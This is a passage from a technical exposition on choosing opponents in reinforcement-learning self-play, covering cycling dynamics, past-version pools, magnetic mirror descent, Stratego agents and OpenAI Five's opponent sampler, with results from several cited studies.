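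The average over those 250 steps has an exploitability of only 0.006. Each step adds a tenth of a move's payoff to that move's probability, so a move's total payoff over the run is ten times the change in its probability. A probability can't change by more than 1, so after T steps no move's average payoff against the agent's past strategies can exceed 10/T. This bound holds until a probability reaches zero. After that, the step size must shrink for the average's exploitability to fall to zero.

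For a step of size η the multiplier is 1 + 3η², so smaller steps slow the spiral but don't turn it inwards. With infinitely small steps the policy would circle at a constant distance from the equilibrium. In the experiments in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, learners that always faced the latest agent also orbited the equilibria of rock-paper-scissors and of matching pennies, a game in which one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. Regularisation, an extra term that pulls the policy towards randomness or towards a reference policy, can turn the spiral inwards.

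### Why it worked in backgammon, chess and Go

Given this behaviour, the rule's success in board games needs explaining. TD-Gammon learned from games in which one network played both sides. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go program, used the best version so far for both players. Its successor AlphaZero, which also learned chess and shogi, used the latest network.

In these games, unlike in rock-paper-scissors, both players see the whole position and move in turn. Working backwards from the final positions gives a best move for every position, even with dice, so an optimal player never needs to randomise. These games therefore have a deterministic equilibrium, which rock-paper-scissors lacks, and a deterministic latest policy could settle there, although training may not find it.

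How well self-play against the latest copy works also depends on whether the game is transitive. *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) proves that any symmetric zero-sum game between agents with adjustable parameters is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part, and describes transitive games as the natural setting for self-play. In the simplest transitive case, each policy has a strength f and the payoff is the difference in strength, u(a, b) = f(a) − f(b). The direction that improves a policy's payoff is then the direction that improves f, whoever the opponent is. The latest copy is therefore as good a training opponent as any other, and training raises the agent's strength even though its score against the copy stays at zero.

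Real games seem to lie between these extremes. *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki, Gidel et al., 2020) compares their structure to a spinning top, where height represents strength and the width at each height represents how many cycles exist among policies of that strength. An agent can improve past many cycles because a much stronger policy beats every policy in a weaker cycle. Cycles cause less trouble near the top and bottom, where the shape narrows, than in the middle.

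AlphaGo Zero also learned from its searches, not just from the results of its games. According to the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026), the program uses its network to search ahead from each position, then trains the network on the stronger play that the search produces. Search can reveal a good reply that the network alone would have missed, so the agent may learn of a mistake even when its copy would not have exploited it. In backgammon, dice also add variety by leading to positions that neither player would have chosen.

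Attacks on KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, show that a program can be extremely strong on average and still be highly exploitable. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against frozen versions of KataGo, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. The adversary won more than 97% of games against KataGo at superhuman settings, and 72% when KataGo searched 10 million positions per move. It wins by luring KataGo into losing a large ring-shaped group of stones. Amateurs beat the adversary and KataGo beats amateurs, so the three form a cycle. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them. The first defence was KataGo's own, since its developer had added examples of the ring attack to its training.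 A variant of that attack still won 56% of games when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move, and a different kind of attack won 91% at 512 positions. The second defence was to train attacker and defender in turn for nine rounds. The resulting defender lost 42% of games to the last attacker at 65,536 positions, and a fresh attacker won 81% at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. The third was a Go program that used a vision transformer, a different type of network, and it lost 78% of games at 65,536 positions. Tseng and colleagues regard self-play as a likely cause of these weaknesses, because an opponent with identical strength and reasoning may discourage exploration. They did not train a comparable program with a different sampling rule, so this remains a hypothesis.

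### Sampling from a window of past versions

A common remedy for cycling is to train against some older versions as well. In 2018, work on simulated wrestlers introduced a rule that draws opponents uniformly from a window of recent versions. A parameter δ between 0 and 1 sets how much of the early history to leave out. In Zhang and colleagues' definition, the opponent of the i-th policy comes from versions ⌈δ(i − 1)⌉ to i − 1, where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With δ = 0 the window covers the full history, as in fictitious self-play, and with δ = 1 it contains only the latest version.

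The newest policy then approximately maximises expected utility against the window, but training doesn't constrain its results against older policies. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, a window of the last two policies only slows the cycle. If the agent breaks ties by repeating its previous move, exact best responses settle into the repeating sequence Rock, Rock, Paper, Paper, Scissors, Scissors. Play in this game also cycles for any other fixed window length, given a fixed tie-breaking rule. Only finitely many sequences of moves can fill the window, so play must eventually repeat, and it can't stay on a single move forever because every move loses to another.

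Some designers combine the two rules. *Game-Guided Skill Discovery through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control* (2026) picks the latest saved version as the opponent with a fixed probability and otherwise picks uniformly at random from older ones. It freezes the opponent during each game, because the training objective would keep shifting if the opponent changed along with the agent.

Hernandez and colleagues compared these rules on a repeated version of rock-paper-scissors. Each game lasted ten rounds, the players could remember the last three, and the player with the higher total won. The agents learned with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update can change the policy. The researchers saved 100 versions of each agent over 12,800 games, then played every pair of versions from the same run against each other 30 times and put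 the win rates in a matrix. If training brought steady progress, every version would beat all earlier ones and lose to all later ones.

The agent that trained against its latest copy cycled, as expected. Each version beat its immediate predecessor, lost to its immediate successor, and alternately won and lost against more distant versions. Agents trained with the later half of the history as the window tended to beat the versions inside it and lose to those just outside it. Their wins and losses were also more lopsided than with the full history, which suggests they had specialised against a smaller set of opponents. Training against the full history came closest to steady progress, with each version beating most of the earlier ones.

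The full-history agent did well despite the bias of uniform sampling towards early policies. To correct for that bias, Hernandez and colleagues weight each policy by the inverse square of its age. This evens out the total number of meetings but concentrates them in the few games after a policy enters the pool. The agent then trains mostly against its recent selves, and in their experiments the cycles returned. They suggest that the correction goes too far. In a game this cyclic, the extra meetings with old opponents may stop the agent from forgetting how to beat them.

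The ranking changed when Hernandez and colleagues compared whole collections of saved versions, letting each side choose its best mixture from its own collection. Latest-opponent self-play then did better than training on the full history, although the differences shrank towards zero as training continued. Their explanation is that the cycle quickly produces a Rock player, a Paper player and a Scissors player, and a mixture of these three can form an equilibrium. A designer who kept every version and chose the right mixture would have had a strong player, even though no single version was any good. Each matrix comes from one training run, which Hernandez and colleagues describe as representative of many, and a win rate over 30 games has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so the broad patterns are more trustworthy than any individual entry.

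Evidence from a more complicated game also favours varied opponents. *ShuttleArena* (2026) trained agents to play badminton in a physics simulation and compared training against only the newest version with training against a broader selection, using five independent runs per method. Individual runs varied, but on the whole agents kept improving for longer with the broader selection. Later versions usually beat earlier ones, but some policies did well against recent opponents and remained vulnerable to an older style.

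### Current and past opponents in Big 2

*Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* (Patwa, 2026) suggests the opposite. In Big 2, a card game, four players compete to get rid of their cards first, and none can see the others' hands. Patwa trained agents for 5,000 batches of 64 games each against one of three kinds of opponent: the current policy, a mixture of the current policy and up to 20 saved versions, or a fixed rule-based player named Smart. After training, each agent played 1,000 games against three copies of a fixed opponent, which was either Random, which chose legal moves at random, Greedy, which played its weakest legal cards, or Smart, which followed more careful rules. An agent as good as its opponents would win 25% of these games. Patwa trained agents with both PPO and Monte Carlo Q, which estimates the value of each action from the final scores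 of games.

| Learning method | Training opponents | Wins against Random | Wins against Greedy | Wins against Smart |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Current policy | 90.1% | 64.8% | 43.5% |
| PPO | Current and saved versions | 88.7% | 61.6% | 40.6% |
| PPO | Smart only | 83.9% | 55.4% | 37.8% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current policy | 80.5% | 50.2% | 32.5% |
| Monte Carlo Q | Current and saved versions | 75.4% | 44.1% | 28.8% |
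| Monte Carlo Q | Smart only | 77.9% | 46.7% | 29.9% |

The current policy was the best training opponent in every comparison. Agents trained against it did better against Smart than agents trained against Smart did. Patwa suggests that a fixed opponent keeps leading the game into the same narrow range of situations, while old versions make mistakes that the agent has already learned to exploit. The current policy always matches the agent's level, so a short training run focuses on weaknesses that still matter. Patwa notes that with longer training, the diversity of saved versions might improve robustness.

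The advantage over saved versions is small for PPO and larger for Monte Carlo Q. Each of the three PPO differences is less than 1.5 times the standard error expected from 1,000 games, and every entry comes from a single training run, so variation between runs adds further uncertainty. When the current policy occupied all four seats, the algorithm collected training examples from all of them. In the other conditions it collected them only from the learner's side, which could mean as little as a quarter of the data for the same number of games. Some or all of the advantage may come from this extra data rather than from better opponents.

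The Big 2 and rock-paper-scissors studies also measured success differently. Patwa recorded average results against three outside opponents, a test of expected utility. Hernandez and colleagues' matrices showed whether an agent could still beat its own past versions. An agent can do well on the first measure and badly on the second. AlphaStar's designers found this in StarCraft II, where plain self-play produced agents that were strong overall but more forgetful. Neither study measured exploitability, and in a four-player game like Big 2 even an equilibrium strategy would lack the guarantee it has in a two-player zero-sum game.

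## Self-play against the latest copy with regularisation

An agent that always plays against its latest copy can converge to a stable mixed policy if regularisation pulls its updates towards a reference policy. Regularisation changes the solution concept that training approaches without changing how opponents are sampled.

### Turning the spiral inwards

In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, gradient steps of size 0.1 multiplied the squared distance from the uniform mixture by 1.03 each time. Now add a pull of strength α towards the uniform mixture. If d is again the difference between the current policy and that mixture, and g the payoffs of the three moves, one step gives

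d_new = (1 − 0.1α) · d + 0.1 · g.

The payoff part is still at right angles to d, and its squared length is still 0.03 · |d|². The multiplier therefore becomes (1 − 0.1α)² + 0.03, which is below 1 once α exceeds about 0.151. With α = 0.2, the policy spirals inwards and its distance from equilibrium halves about every 144 steps, compared with about every eight steps when α = 1.

For small steps, the threshold is roughly 1.5 times the step size, so even a weak pull works if the steps are small enough.

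Regularising towards the uniform mixture doesn't change where training settles in this game, because that mixture is also the equilibrium. In weighted rock-paper-scissors the equilibrium isn't uniform, so regularisation makes training settle away from it.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, studied a general method of this kind, which they call magnetic mirror descent. Each player moves from its current policy πₜ to

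πₜ₊₁ = arg max over π of Σ π(a) · q(a) − α · KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) · KL(π, πₜ).

The first term is the expected payoff, where q(a) is what action a earns against the current opponent. Alone, it would produce a best response and the familiar cycle. The second term penalises distance from a reference policy ρ, the "magnet", and the temperature α sets its weight. KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, Σ π(a) · ln(π(a)/ρ(a)), which is zero when the two policies are identical. If ρ is uniform, the penalty is equivalent to a bonus for entropy, a measure of how random the policy is. The third term penalises distance from the current policy, so a smaller step size η means a smaller change.

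In the solution, πₜ₊₁(a) is proportional to [πₜ(a) · ρ(a)^(αη) · e^(ηq(a))]^(1/(1+αη)). In weighted rock-paper-scissors with a uniform starting policy and magnet, temperature α = 1 and step size η = 0.1, the expected payoffs against the uniform copy are 1/3 for Rock, 0 for Paper and −1/3 for Scissors. One update raises the probability of Rock from 33.3% to 34.3% and lowers that of Scissors to 32.3%, while Paper barely changes.

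Sokota and colleagues proved that these updates converge if η is at most α/L², where L measures how much one player's payoffs change when the other's policy changes. For a payoff table, L is the largest entry. A bound on the divergence from the solution then shrinks by a factor of 1 + ηα at every step. The guarantee covers the latest policy, so training doesn't require storing or averaging old ones.

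### The limit is a quantal response equilibrium

With a fixed uniform magnet, the solution is a quantal response equilibrium. Each player's policy maximises expected payoff plus α times its own entropy, given the other's policy. Better actions are more likely, but every action keeps some probability. In a symmetric game with one decision, the equilibrium policy x satisfies

x(a) ∝ e^(u(a, x)/α),

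where u(a, x) is the payoff of action a against x. The next table gives the solutions for weighted rock-paper-scissors.

| Temperature α | Rock | Paper | Scissors | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.344 | 0.334 | 0.322 | 0.31 |
| 1 | 0.372 | 0.389 | 0.239 | 0.13 |
| 0.1 | 0.269 | 0.497 | 0.235 | 0.034 |
| 0.01 | 0.252 | 0.500 | 0.248 | 0.0035 |
| Nash equilibrium | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0 |

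At temperature 1, an opponent who always plays Paper gains 0.13 a round. More training with the same settings cannot remove this weakness, because under this solution concept the agent gives up some payoff to play more randomly.

Lowering the temperature brings the solution closer to a Nash equilibrium but slows learning. The largest payoff here is 2, so the theorem allows a step size of up to 1/4 at temperature 1, and the bound halves in just over three steps. At temperature 0.1, the largest allowed step size is 1/40, and the bound takes about 278 steps to halve. A natural compromise is to start with a high temperature and a large step size, then reduce both during training.

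The other route keeps the temperature fixed and moves the magnet. Each time training converges, the designer makes the resulting policy the new magnet and resumes training. If training then leaves the policy equal to its magnet, the pull vanishes and the policy must be a best response to itself, and therefore a Nash equilibrium strategy. In weighted rock-paper-scissors at temperature 1, the first solution has an exploitability of 0.13. Moving the magnet four times gives 0.16, 0.12, 0.06 and 0.12 in turn. Exploitability can rise temporarily because the solutions circle the equilibrium as they approach it. Near the equilibrium, each move reduces the remaining distance by about 18%.

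The proof has limits that matter for larger games. It covers games with a single decision, but it covers games with many decisions only if the algorithm works with probabilities of whole sequences of actions. Reinforcement learning instead applies the update separately in each situation. Sokota and colleagues had no guarantee for that version, although it converged in their tests on four small games. The proof also doesn't cover a falling temperature or a moving magnet, and *NashDreamer* (2026) still reports no known convergence result for either variant.

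In experiments on small games, both variants nevertheless matched or beat counterfactual regret minimisation, a standard equilibrium-finding method from computer poker. An improved version of that method performed best.

### Stratego

In the board wargame Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, and a piece's type stays hidden until it fights. Google DeepMind (2022) trained DeepNash to play the game through regularised self-play, and it reached the all-time top three on the online platform Gravon. Its algorithm, regularised Nash dynamics (R-NaD), builds the pull into the rewards while keeping the game zero-sum. *EMAgnet* (Maidment, Lanier and colleagues, 2026) describes R-NaD as pulling towards a snapshot of the policy and periodically replacing that snapshot, so DeepNash has a moving magnet.

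DeepMind said that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium, but nobody can calculate a policy's exploitability in Stratego, which has more than 10³³ possible piece arrangements, so the evidence was DeepNash's record against people. It won 42 of 50 games on Gravon, where its opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. At a demonstration during the 2023 world championship, it won 19 games and lost 9. It lost most of its games against the highest-ranked players it met.

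Those details come from *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* by Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), who built a stronger rival, Ataraxos. It beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos would not adapt and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. A determined expert's failure to find a weakness is better evidence of robustness than a high ranking, though it doesn't bound exploitability.

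Ataraxos learned from games against its current or very recent policy. For moves, regularisation pulls the policy towards a magnet that picks a movable piece at random and then a random legal move for that piece. The pull has weight 0.05/t^0.3 at training iteration t, falling from 0.05 to about 0.002 over some 42,000 iterations. If the pull weakened too quickly, the agent improved fast at first but then lost its randomness, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit. If it weakened too slowly, the agent's playing strength remained underdeveloped.

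When Sokota and colleagues played 22 saved versions against one another, later versions generally beat earlier ones. Latest-opponent training therefore made roughly steady progress in a game where good play requires mixing, which it did not do in Hernandez and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors experiment. Training used less than $8,000 of computing, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash.

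During a match, Ataraxos guesses the hidden pieces, simulates possible continuations with its own network playing both sides, and makes one more regularised update before choosing a move. This search raised its Elo rating, a measure of playing strength, from 2095 to 2218. Without the penalty for departing from the network's policy, search instead lowered the rating to 1733. Sokota and colleagues attribute the drop to the search overfitting to quirks of its own network that other opponents did not share.

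Unlike the output rules discussed so far, this one deploys a network whose weights are an exponential moving average, in which recent versions count most. In tests with three training runs, the averaged network played at least as well as the latest one and varied less between runs. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) also found that averaged weights consistently gave the stronger player. However, a network with averaged weights can behave unlike any mixture of the original networks' policies, so the guarantees for average policies do not apply to it.

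### Seven methods compared in five large games

Tests against people don't measure exploitability. Researchers usually calculate it in small games, and those results may not hold in large ones. *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* (Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2025) presents software that computes exploitability exactly for five games with millions of distinct situations. One is Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. The other four are versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex, a game of connecting opposite edges, played on nine-cell boards where players can't see each other's moves. A player who tries to take an occupied cell chooses again in the standard versions and loses the turn in the "abrupt" ones.

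Rudolph and colleagues suspected that generic policy gradient methods had a worse reputation than they deserved. Such methods adjust a policy directly to raise its expected reward. Many already include an entropy bonus and a limit on each update, so they resemble magnetic mirror descent. The comparison included three of them: PPO, PPG (phasic policy gradient, a relative of PPO) and magnetic mirror descent itself. All three trained in self-play with a single network for both players. Their four rivals were:

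- neural fictitious self-play;
- PSRO (policy-space response oracles), based on double oracle, which repeatedly adds a best response to an equilibrium mixture of the existing pool;
- ESCHER, based on counterfactual regret minimisation;
- R-NaD, the algorithm behind DeepNash.

For each of the 35 combinations of game and method, Rudolph and colleagues tried 50 settings with three runs each. They then ran the best five ten more times with new random seeds, to avoid rewarding lucky runs. In total, they did 7,000 training runs of 10 million steps each.

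None of the four other methods outperformed the policy gradient methods, which performed about equally well. ESCHER was uncompetitive in every game. Neural fictitious self-play and R-NaD matched or came close to the best methods in some cases but usually did worse. Direct matches gave a similar ranking.

PSRO's results show how large the gap could be. An exploitability of 1 means the agent loses every game to a best responder, whichever side it plays. In the table, the 10th percentile is the level that the best tenth of PSRO's settings reached or beat.

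| Game | Distinct situations | Value to the first player | PSRO exploitability, 10th percentile | PSRO exploitability, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liar's Dice | 15.7 million | 0.018 | not reported | not reported |
| Dark Hex | 6.1 million | 1.000 | 0.72 | 1.00 |
| Abrupt Dark Hex | 27.3 million | 0.384 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 6.0 million | 0.667 | 0.79 | 0.99 |
| Abrupt Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe | 23.3 million | 0.550 | 0.80 | 0.99 |

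By comparison, when Rudolph and colleagues tested their version of magnetic mirror descent, a trained opponent gained only about 0.14 against it in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in Abrupt Dark Hex, though a perfect opponent might gain more. Dark Hex was the only board game in which PSRO sometimes found an equilibrium. This may be because the first player has a deterministic strategy that always wins, so a method based on best responses doesn't need to learn to mix strategies.

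Slow convergence probably contributed to the older approaches' weak results. Rudolph and colleagues also ran exact versions of several algorithms, without neural networks, for 512 iterations. In the three board games without a forced win, fictitious play ended with an exploitability about 190 to 800 times that of a modern form of counterfactual regret minimisation.

Much of the policy gradient methods' success depended on the entropy bonus. The best average results came with coefficients between 0.05 and 0.2, while the defaults in seven popular software libraries range from 0 to 0.01. PPO had performed much worse in Sokota and colleagues' 2022 experiments, which used a library's default settings, and its exploitability did not reliably fall between 1 million and 10 million steps. The two studies differ in other details, but the entropy results suggest that many earlier failures of self-play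 against the latest copy came from weak regularisation rather than the choice of opponent.

Rudolph and colleagues do not regard their hypothesis as established. Four of the five games are similar, and they tested only one method from each rival family, although dozens of variants exist. Exploitability was still falling for all the methods in preliminary longer runs, so the ranking might change with more training. Tuning for the policy gradient methods also started from an entropy coefficient of 0.05, which was already known to suit magnetic mirror descent, while most other settings started from published defaults. They did retest PSRO with each best response trained for up to 20 times as many games, but its results got worse.

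### A reference that follows the agent

A uniform magnet pulls towards every action, including useless ones. This matters most in games where few sequences of actions accomplish anything. Maidment and colleagues therefore replaced the uniform magnet in PPO with a moving average of the agent's own network weights. After each update, the magnet's weights θ_mag move a small fraction τ of the way towards the current weights θ:

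θ_mag ← (1 − τ) · θ_mag + τ · θ.

As the agent abandons bad actions, the probability that the magnet assigns to them gradually falls towards zero. The magnet still gives some probability to actions that the agent used recently, which discourages the policy from switching abruptly to a single action.

EMAgnet was tested on three small games: rock-paper-scissors with unequal stakes, four-card Goofspiel (a bidding game), and three-card Kuhn poker. A second version of each game added a forfeit action that is worse than any ordinary loss. In a third version, players had to walk across a grid to select an action and forfeited if they didn't arrive in time. In the grid version of rock-paper-scissors, each target is four steps away and the player has four moves. With five options per move, there are 625 possible walks, of which at most 18 reach a target, so a uniformly random player forfeits at least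 97% of the time.

The next table compares final exploitability, averaged over 24 runs. Both baselines used a uniform magnet, with either a linear or a power-law schedule for weakening its pull.

| Game | Uniform, linear | Uniform, power law | EMAgnet, latest policy | EMAgnet, averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock-paper-scissors | 0.240 | 0.311 | 0.314 | 0.249 |
| Goofspiel | 0.031 | 0.037 | 0.015 | 0.007 |
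| Kuhn poker | 0.026 | 0.022 | 0.013 | 0.013 |
| Rock-paper-scissors with forfeit | 0.338 | 0.436 | 0.275 | 0.201 |
| Goofspiel with forfeit | 0.030 | 0.033 | 0.021 | 0.017 |
| Kuhn poker with forfeit | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.011 | 0.009 |
| Rock-paper-scissors on a grid | 0.367 | 0.500 | 0.281 | 0.179 |
| Goofspiel on a grid | 0.683 | 0.429 | 0.280 | 0.105 |
| Kuhn poker on a grid | 0.055 | 0.044 | 0.032 | 0.032 |

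In plain rock-paper-scissors, Maidment and colleagues found no significant difference between EMAgnet and the baselines. In each of the other eight games, at least one of EMAgnet's two policies was significantly less exploitable than both baselines. The grid version of rock-paper-scissors shows why. While the pull toward uniform play was strong, the agent kept forfeiting. By the time the pull had weakened enough for the agent to reach the targets, it was too weak to encourage mixing, and the agent settled near a single move. EMAgnet kept its pull constant and continued to circle near the equilibrium.

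Training with a moving magnet is meant to reach a Nash equilibrium for the reason given above, but EMAgnet has no proof that it does. Even in plain rock-paper-scissors, every method remained clearly exploitable after extensive tuning. The comparison doesn't fully isolate the moving magnet's effect, because EMAgnet could keep a small entropy bonus. All nine games are small enough for exact calculation, so the results don't show how much the method would help in a game the size of Stratego.

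## OpenAI Five: mostly the latest copy, partly the hardest past versions

OpenAI Five, OpenAI's program for playing the video game Dota 2, beat the game's world champions in April 2019. It trained against both kinds of opponent described so far. It played 80% of its training games against its latest copy and the other 20% against saved past versions, facing the harder ones more often.

In Dota 2, two teams of five players each defend a base, and a team wins by destroying the main building in the other team's base. Each player controls one hero with its own abilities, and a team sees only the parts of the map near its own units and buildings. A game lasts about 45 minutes, or about 20,000 decisions for each hero. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2021) describes OpenAI Five, in which five copies of one neural network of about 159 million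 parameters control the five heroes. The network learned with PPO in a single run from June 2018 to April 2019. OpenAI limited the game to 17 of its 117 heroes, removed a few items, and left some tasks, such as buying items, to hand-written rules.

Berner and colleagues included past versions to prevent "strategy collapse", the forgetting that latest-copy self-play can cause. Three of the project's researchers had already seen signs of this with simulated wrestlers. In *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition* (2017), Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues trained agents with four different windows of past opponents, then matched them against one another. The agents trained only against the latest opponent did worst. The best window length seemed to depend on the agent's body. An untrained four-legged "ant" is still a reasonable opponent in a small arena, but an untrained humanoid falls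 over within a few steps. OpenAI Five's rule doesn't need a window fixed in advance, because it uses game results to determine which past versions are still worth playing.

Berner and colleagues published no comparison of the 80/20 split with other splits, and they say they set many details of the system without full tests. *FootsiesGym* (2026), a benchmark based on a fighting game, uses the same split with AlphaStar's weighting of past versions. In Patwa's Big 2 results, past opponents made agents slightly worse, which suggests that the benefit isn't universal.

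### How past versions lose probability

Every 10 iterations (an iteration is 32 gradient steps), a copy of the current agent joins the pool. Each of the N versions in the pool has a quality score qᵢ, and the sampling rule draws version i with probability

pᵢ = e^(qᵢ) / Σ e^(qⱼ).

A new copy starts with the highest score already in the pool. When the agent beats version i, the score changes to

qᵢ − η/(N · pᵢ), with η = 0.01.

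When the past version wins, no score changes. Scores therefore only fall, and a version becomes more likely to be the next opponent only when the other versions' scores fall faster than its own.

Dividing by pᵢ corrects for unequal sampling. In a pool of 100, a version with probability 1/100 loses 0.01 from its score each time the agent beats it. A version with probability 1/1,000 is sampled a tenth as often but loses 0.1 per defeat.

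The long-run effect follows from a short calculation, which is a derivation from the rule and not a claim that Berner and colleagues make. Let wᵢ be the agent's win rate against version i. In a game against a past opponent, the chance of drawing version i and beating it is pᵢ · wᵢ, so the expected change in its score is

−pᵢ · wᵢ · η/(N · pᵢ) = −(η/N) · wᵢ.

The sampling probability cancels. On average, each version's score falls in proportion to how often the agent beats it, however rarely the two meet.

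Suppose the pool holds 100 versions, and the agent beats one of them 95% of the time and another 55%. The gap between their scores grows by 0.0001 × 0.40 = 0.00004 per past-opponent game. After about 25,000 such games the gap reaches 1, and the odds have shifted towards the harder version by a factor of e (about 2.7). After 100,000 games the factor is about 55.

The scores add up results over a version's whole time in the pool, so the rule favours opponents that have been hard overall, which may not be the hardest now. For example, if the agent beat one version more often than another for 100,000 games, then forgot how to beat the easier one and the two win rates swapped, it would take another 100,000 games before the two versions were equally likely to be sampled again.

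It also reacts more slowly as the pool grows. The run had passed 220,000 iterations by April 2019, so if OpenAI never removed a version, the pool held about 22,000. At that size, the same difference in win rates takes about 5.5 million past-opponent games to shift the odds by a factor of e. OpenAI (2019) put the total training experience at about 45,000 years of play, which is roughly 500 million games at 45 minutes each. About 100 million of those were against past versions, so the shift would have taken about a twentieth of the run by the end, compared with a tiny part of it at the start.

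### The growing spread of opponents

Berner and colleagues plotted the opponent distribution at several points early in training. At first the agent rarely played any but recent versions of itself, but later it played many more old ones. The researchers interpret the change as a sign that progress had slowed. While the agent improves quickly, it beats older versions easily and their scores drop. When it improves slowly, versions from much further back can still challenge it.

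The derivation supports this reading. If the agent won equally often against every version, all the scores would fall at the same average rate and new copies would join near the same level. The sampling would then stay close to uniform, as in fictitious self-play. When the agent improves quickly, the sampling moves towards latest-opponent self-play.

However, the factor 1/N could also explain the spread. In a larger pool, each game changes the scores less, so an outclassed version keeps its probability while more new versions join. The distribution would cover more versions even if the agent kept improving at the same pace, so the plotted spread alone can't measure the slowdown.

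### A bandit working against the agent

The score update closely resembles an algorithm for the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses one of several slot machines and sees only that machine's payoff. In *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem*, Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues (2002) studied the case in which an adversary sets the payoffs. Their algorithm Exp3 multiplies the chosen machine's weight by e^(γx/(Kp)), where x is the payoff, p the probability of choosing that machine, K the number of machines and γ a constant. OpenAI's rule has the same form if the machines are past versions, γ is η, and the payoff is −1 when the agent wins and 0 when it loses.

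Exp3 is a bandit version of multiplicative weights, a method that multiplies each option's weight by a factor that depends on its payoff. On this reading, the opponent sampler is a second player whose payoff rises when the agent loses. Auer and colleagues proved that, for a fixed set of options, Exp3's average payoff approaches that of the best single option. Here, that option would be the past version that beats the agent most often over the whole run.

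What happens when such a sampler faces a learner is a standard question in game theory. Freund and Schapire (1996), in *Game Theory, On-line Prediction and Boosting*, considered a player using multiplicative weights against an opponent who makes a best response in every round. They proved that both players' average strategies approach optimal play, including a maximin strategy for the best responder. Applied to a fixed pool, this would push the agent towards the policy whose worst result against its own past is best:

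max over π of minᵢ u(π, θᵢ),

where θᵢ is the i-th past version.

OpenAI Five departs from these conditions. Exp3 sometimes chooses a machine uniformly at random so that it keeps testing them all, but OpenAI's rule does not. The lecture notes for MIT's *Topics in Multiagent Learning* (2024) describe a version of Exp3 without this step, but in that version a machine with a tiny probability may go untested for a long time. The pool also keeps growing, and the agent makes gradual updates instead of best responses. Most importantly, the theorem concerns averages over time. Berner and colleagues compare their method to fictitious play, but note that they learn a distribution over opponents and use the latest policy rather than an average. The rule thus pushes toward maximin, without a guarantee that the deployed policy reaches it.

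### The combined objective

With both kinds of game included, each update of the agent's parameters θ raises an estimate of

0.8 · u(θ, θ̄) + 0.2 · Σ pᵢ · u(θ, θᵢ),

where θ̄ is the latest copy, held fixed during the update. If the sampler had time to find the hardest past versions, the second part would approach 0.2 · minᵢ u(θ, θᵢ). The implied aim is to improve against the current copy while giving a quarter as much weight to the worst result against the past.

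Playing 20% of games against past versions can be too few to stop a cycle. In weighted rock-paper-scissors, suppose the latest copy always plays Rock. Paper earns 0.8 from the games against that copy and loses at most 0.2 in the others, so it averages at least 0.6. Rock can't average more than 0.4, even if every past opponent plays Scissors. The exact best response also beats the latest copy when that copy always plays Paper or Scissors, so the cycle continues whichever past versions the rule draws.

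Past opponents probably help more in Dota 2 than in rock-paper-scissors because the agent can see some of what the other team is doing. A round of rock-paper-scissors allows only one reply, but a Dota 2 game involves thousands of decisions, so one policy can contain a reply to an early group attack and a different reply to a team that spreads out. The 20% of games against past versions then reward the agent for keeping old replies, often without making it weaker against the latest copy.

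The objective doesn't account for strategies that the agent has never played. Suppose a pool for weighted rock-paper-scissors contains only Rock and Paper. The maximin policy against that pool plays Paper three quarters of the time and Scissors one quarter, and it gains 1/4 point per round against either. But an opponent who always plays Scissors gains 3/4 point per round against it. In a game this small, adding copies of the agent to the pool would eventually expose the weakness. But in Dota 2, a useful strategy may require a long series of unusual choices that training never produces.

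OpenAI had seen this problem in an earlier self-play bot for one-on-one games. *More on Dota 2* (2017) reports that a professional beat one version by buying a magic wand early, which no opponent had done in the bot's training. OpenAI then added that purchase to the training options. The top one-on-one player called a later version unbeatable, but visitors to a tournament then played more than 1,000 games against the bot and found three reliable ways to win. One was to lure many computer-controlled soldiers into chasing a hero around the map until the bot's tower fell.

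Under ideal conditions, the combined objective would still limit how much such an opponent could gain. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and training settled on a policy that was a best response to its whole mixture of opponents, with the 20% going only to the hardest past versions. The policy averages zero against its copy, and at most zero against the hardest versions, because the pool now contains copies of it. But a best response in a symmetric zero-sum game never averages less than zero overall, so the average against the hardest versions must also be exactly zero. No policy can then average above zero against the training mixture, which makes the mixture an equilibrium strategy. The latest policy makes up at least 80% of the mixture, so an opponent from outside the pool could average at most 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 against that policy, equivalent to winning 62.5% of games.

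OpenAI Five was far from this ideal. In 2019, Berner and colleagues trained a second agent, Rerun, from scratch for two months in the final version of the game. Rerun used the same opponent rule and about a fifth of the computation, and it won over 98% of games against the final OpenAI Five. On the scale just used, OpenAI Five's exploitability was therefore at least 0.96 out of a maximum of 1. Rerun wasn't trained to exploit OpenAI Five's weaknesses, so the result mainly shows that much stronger play was still possible.

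### Rewards for more than winning

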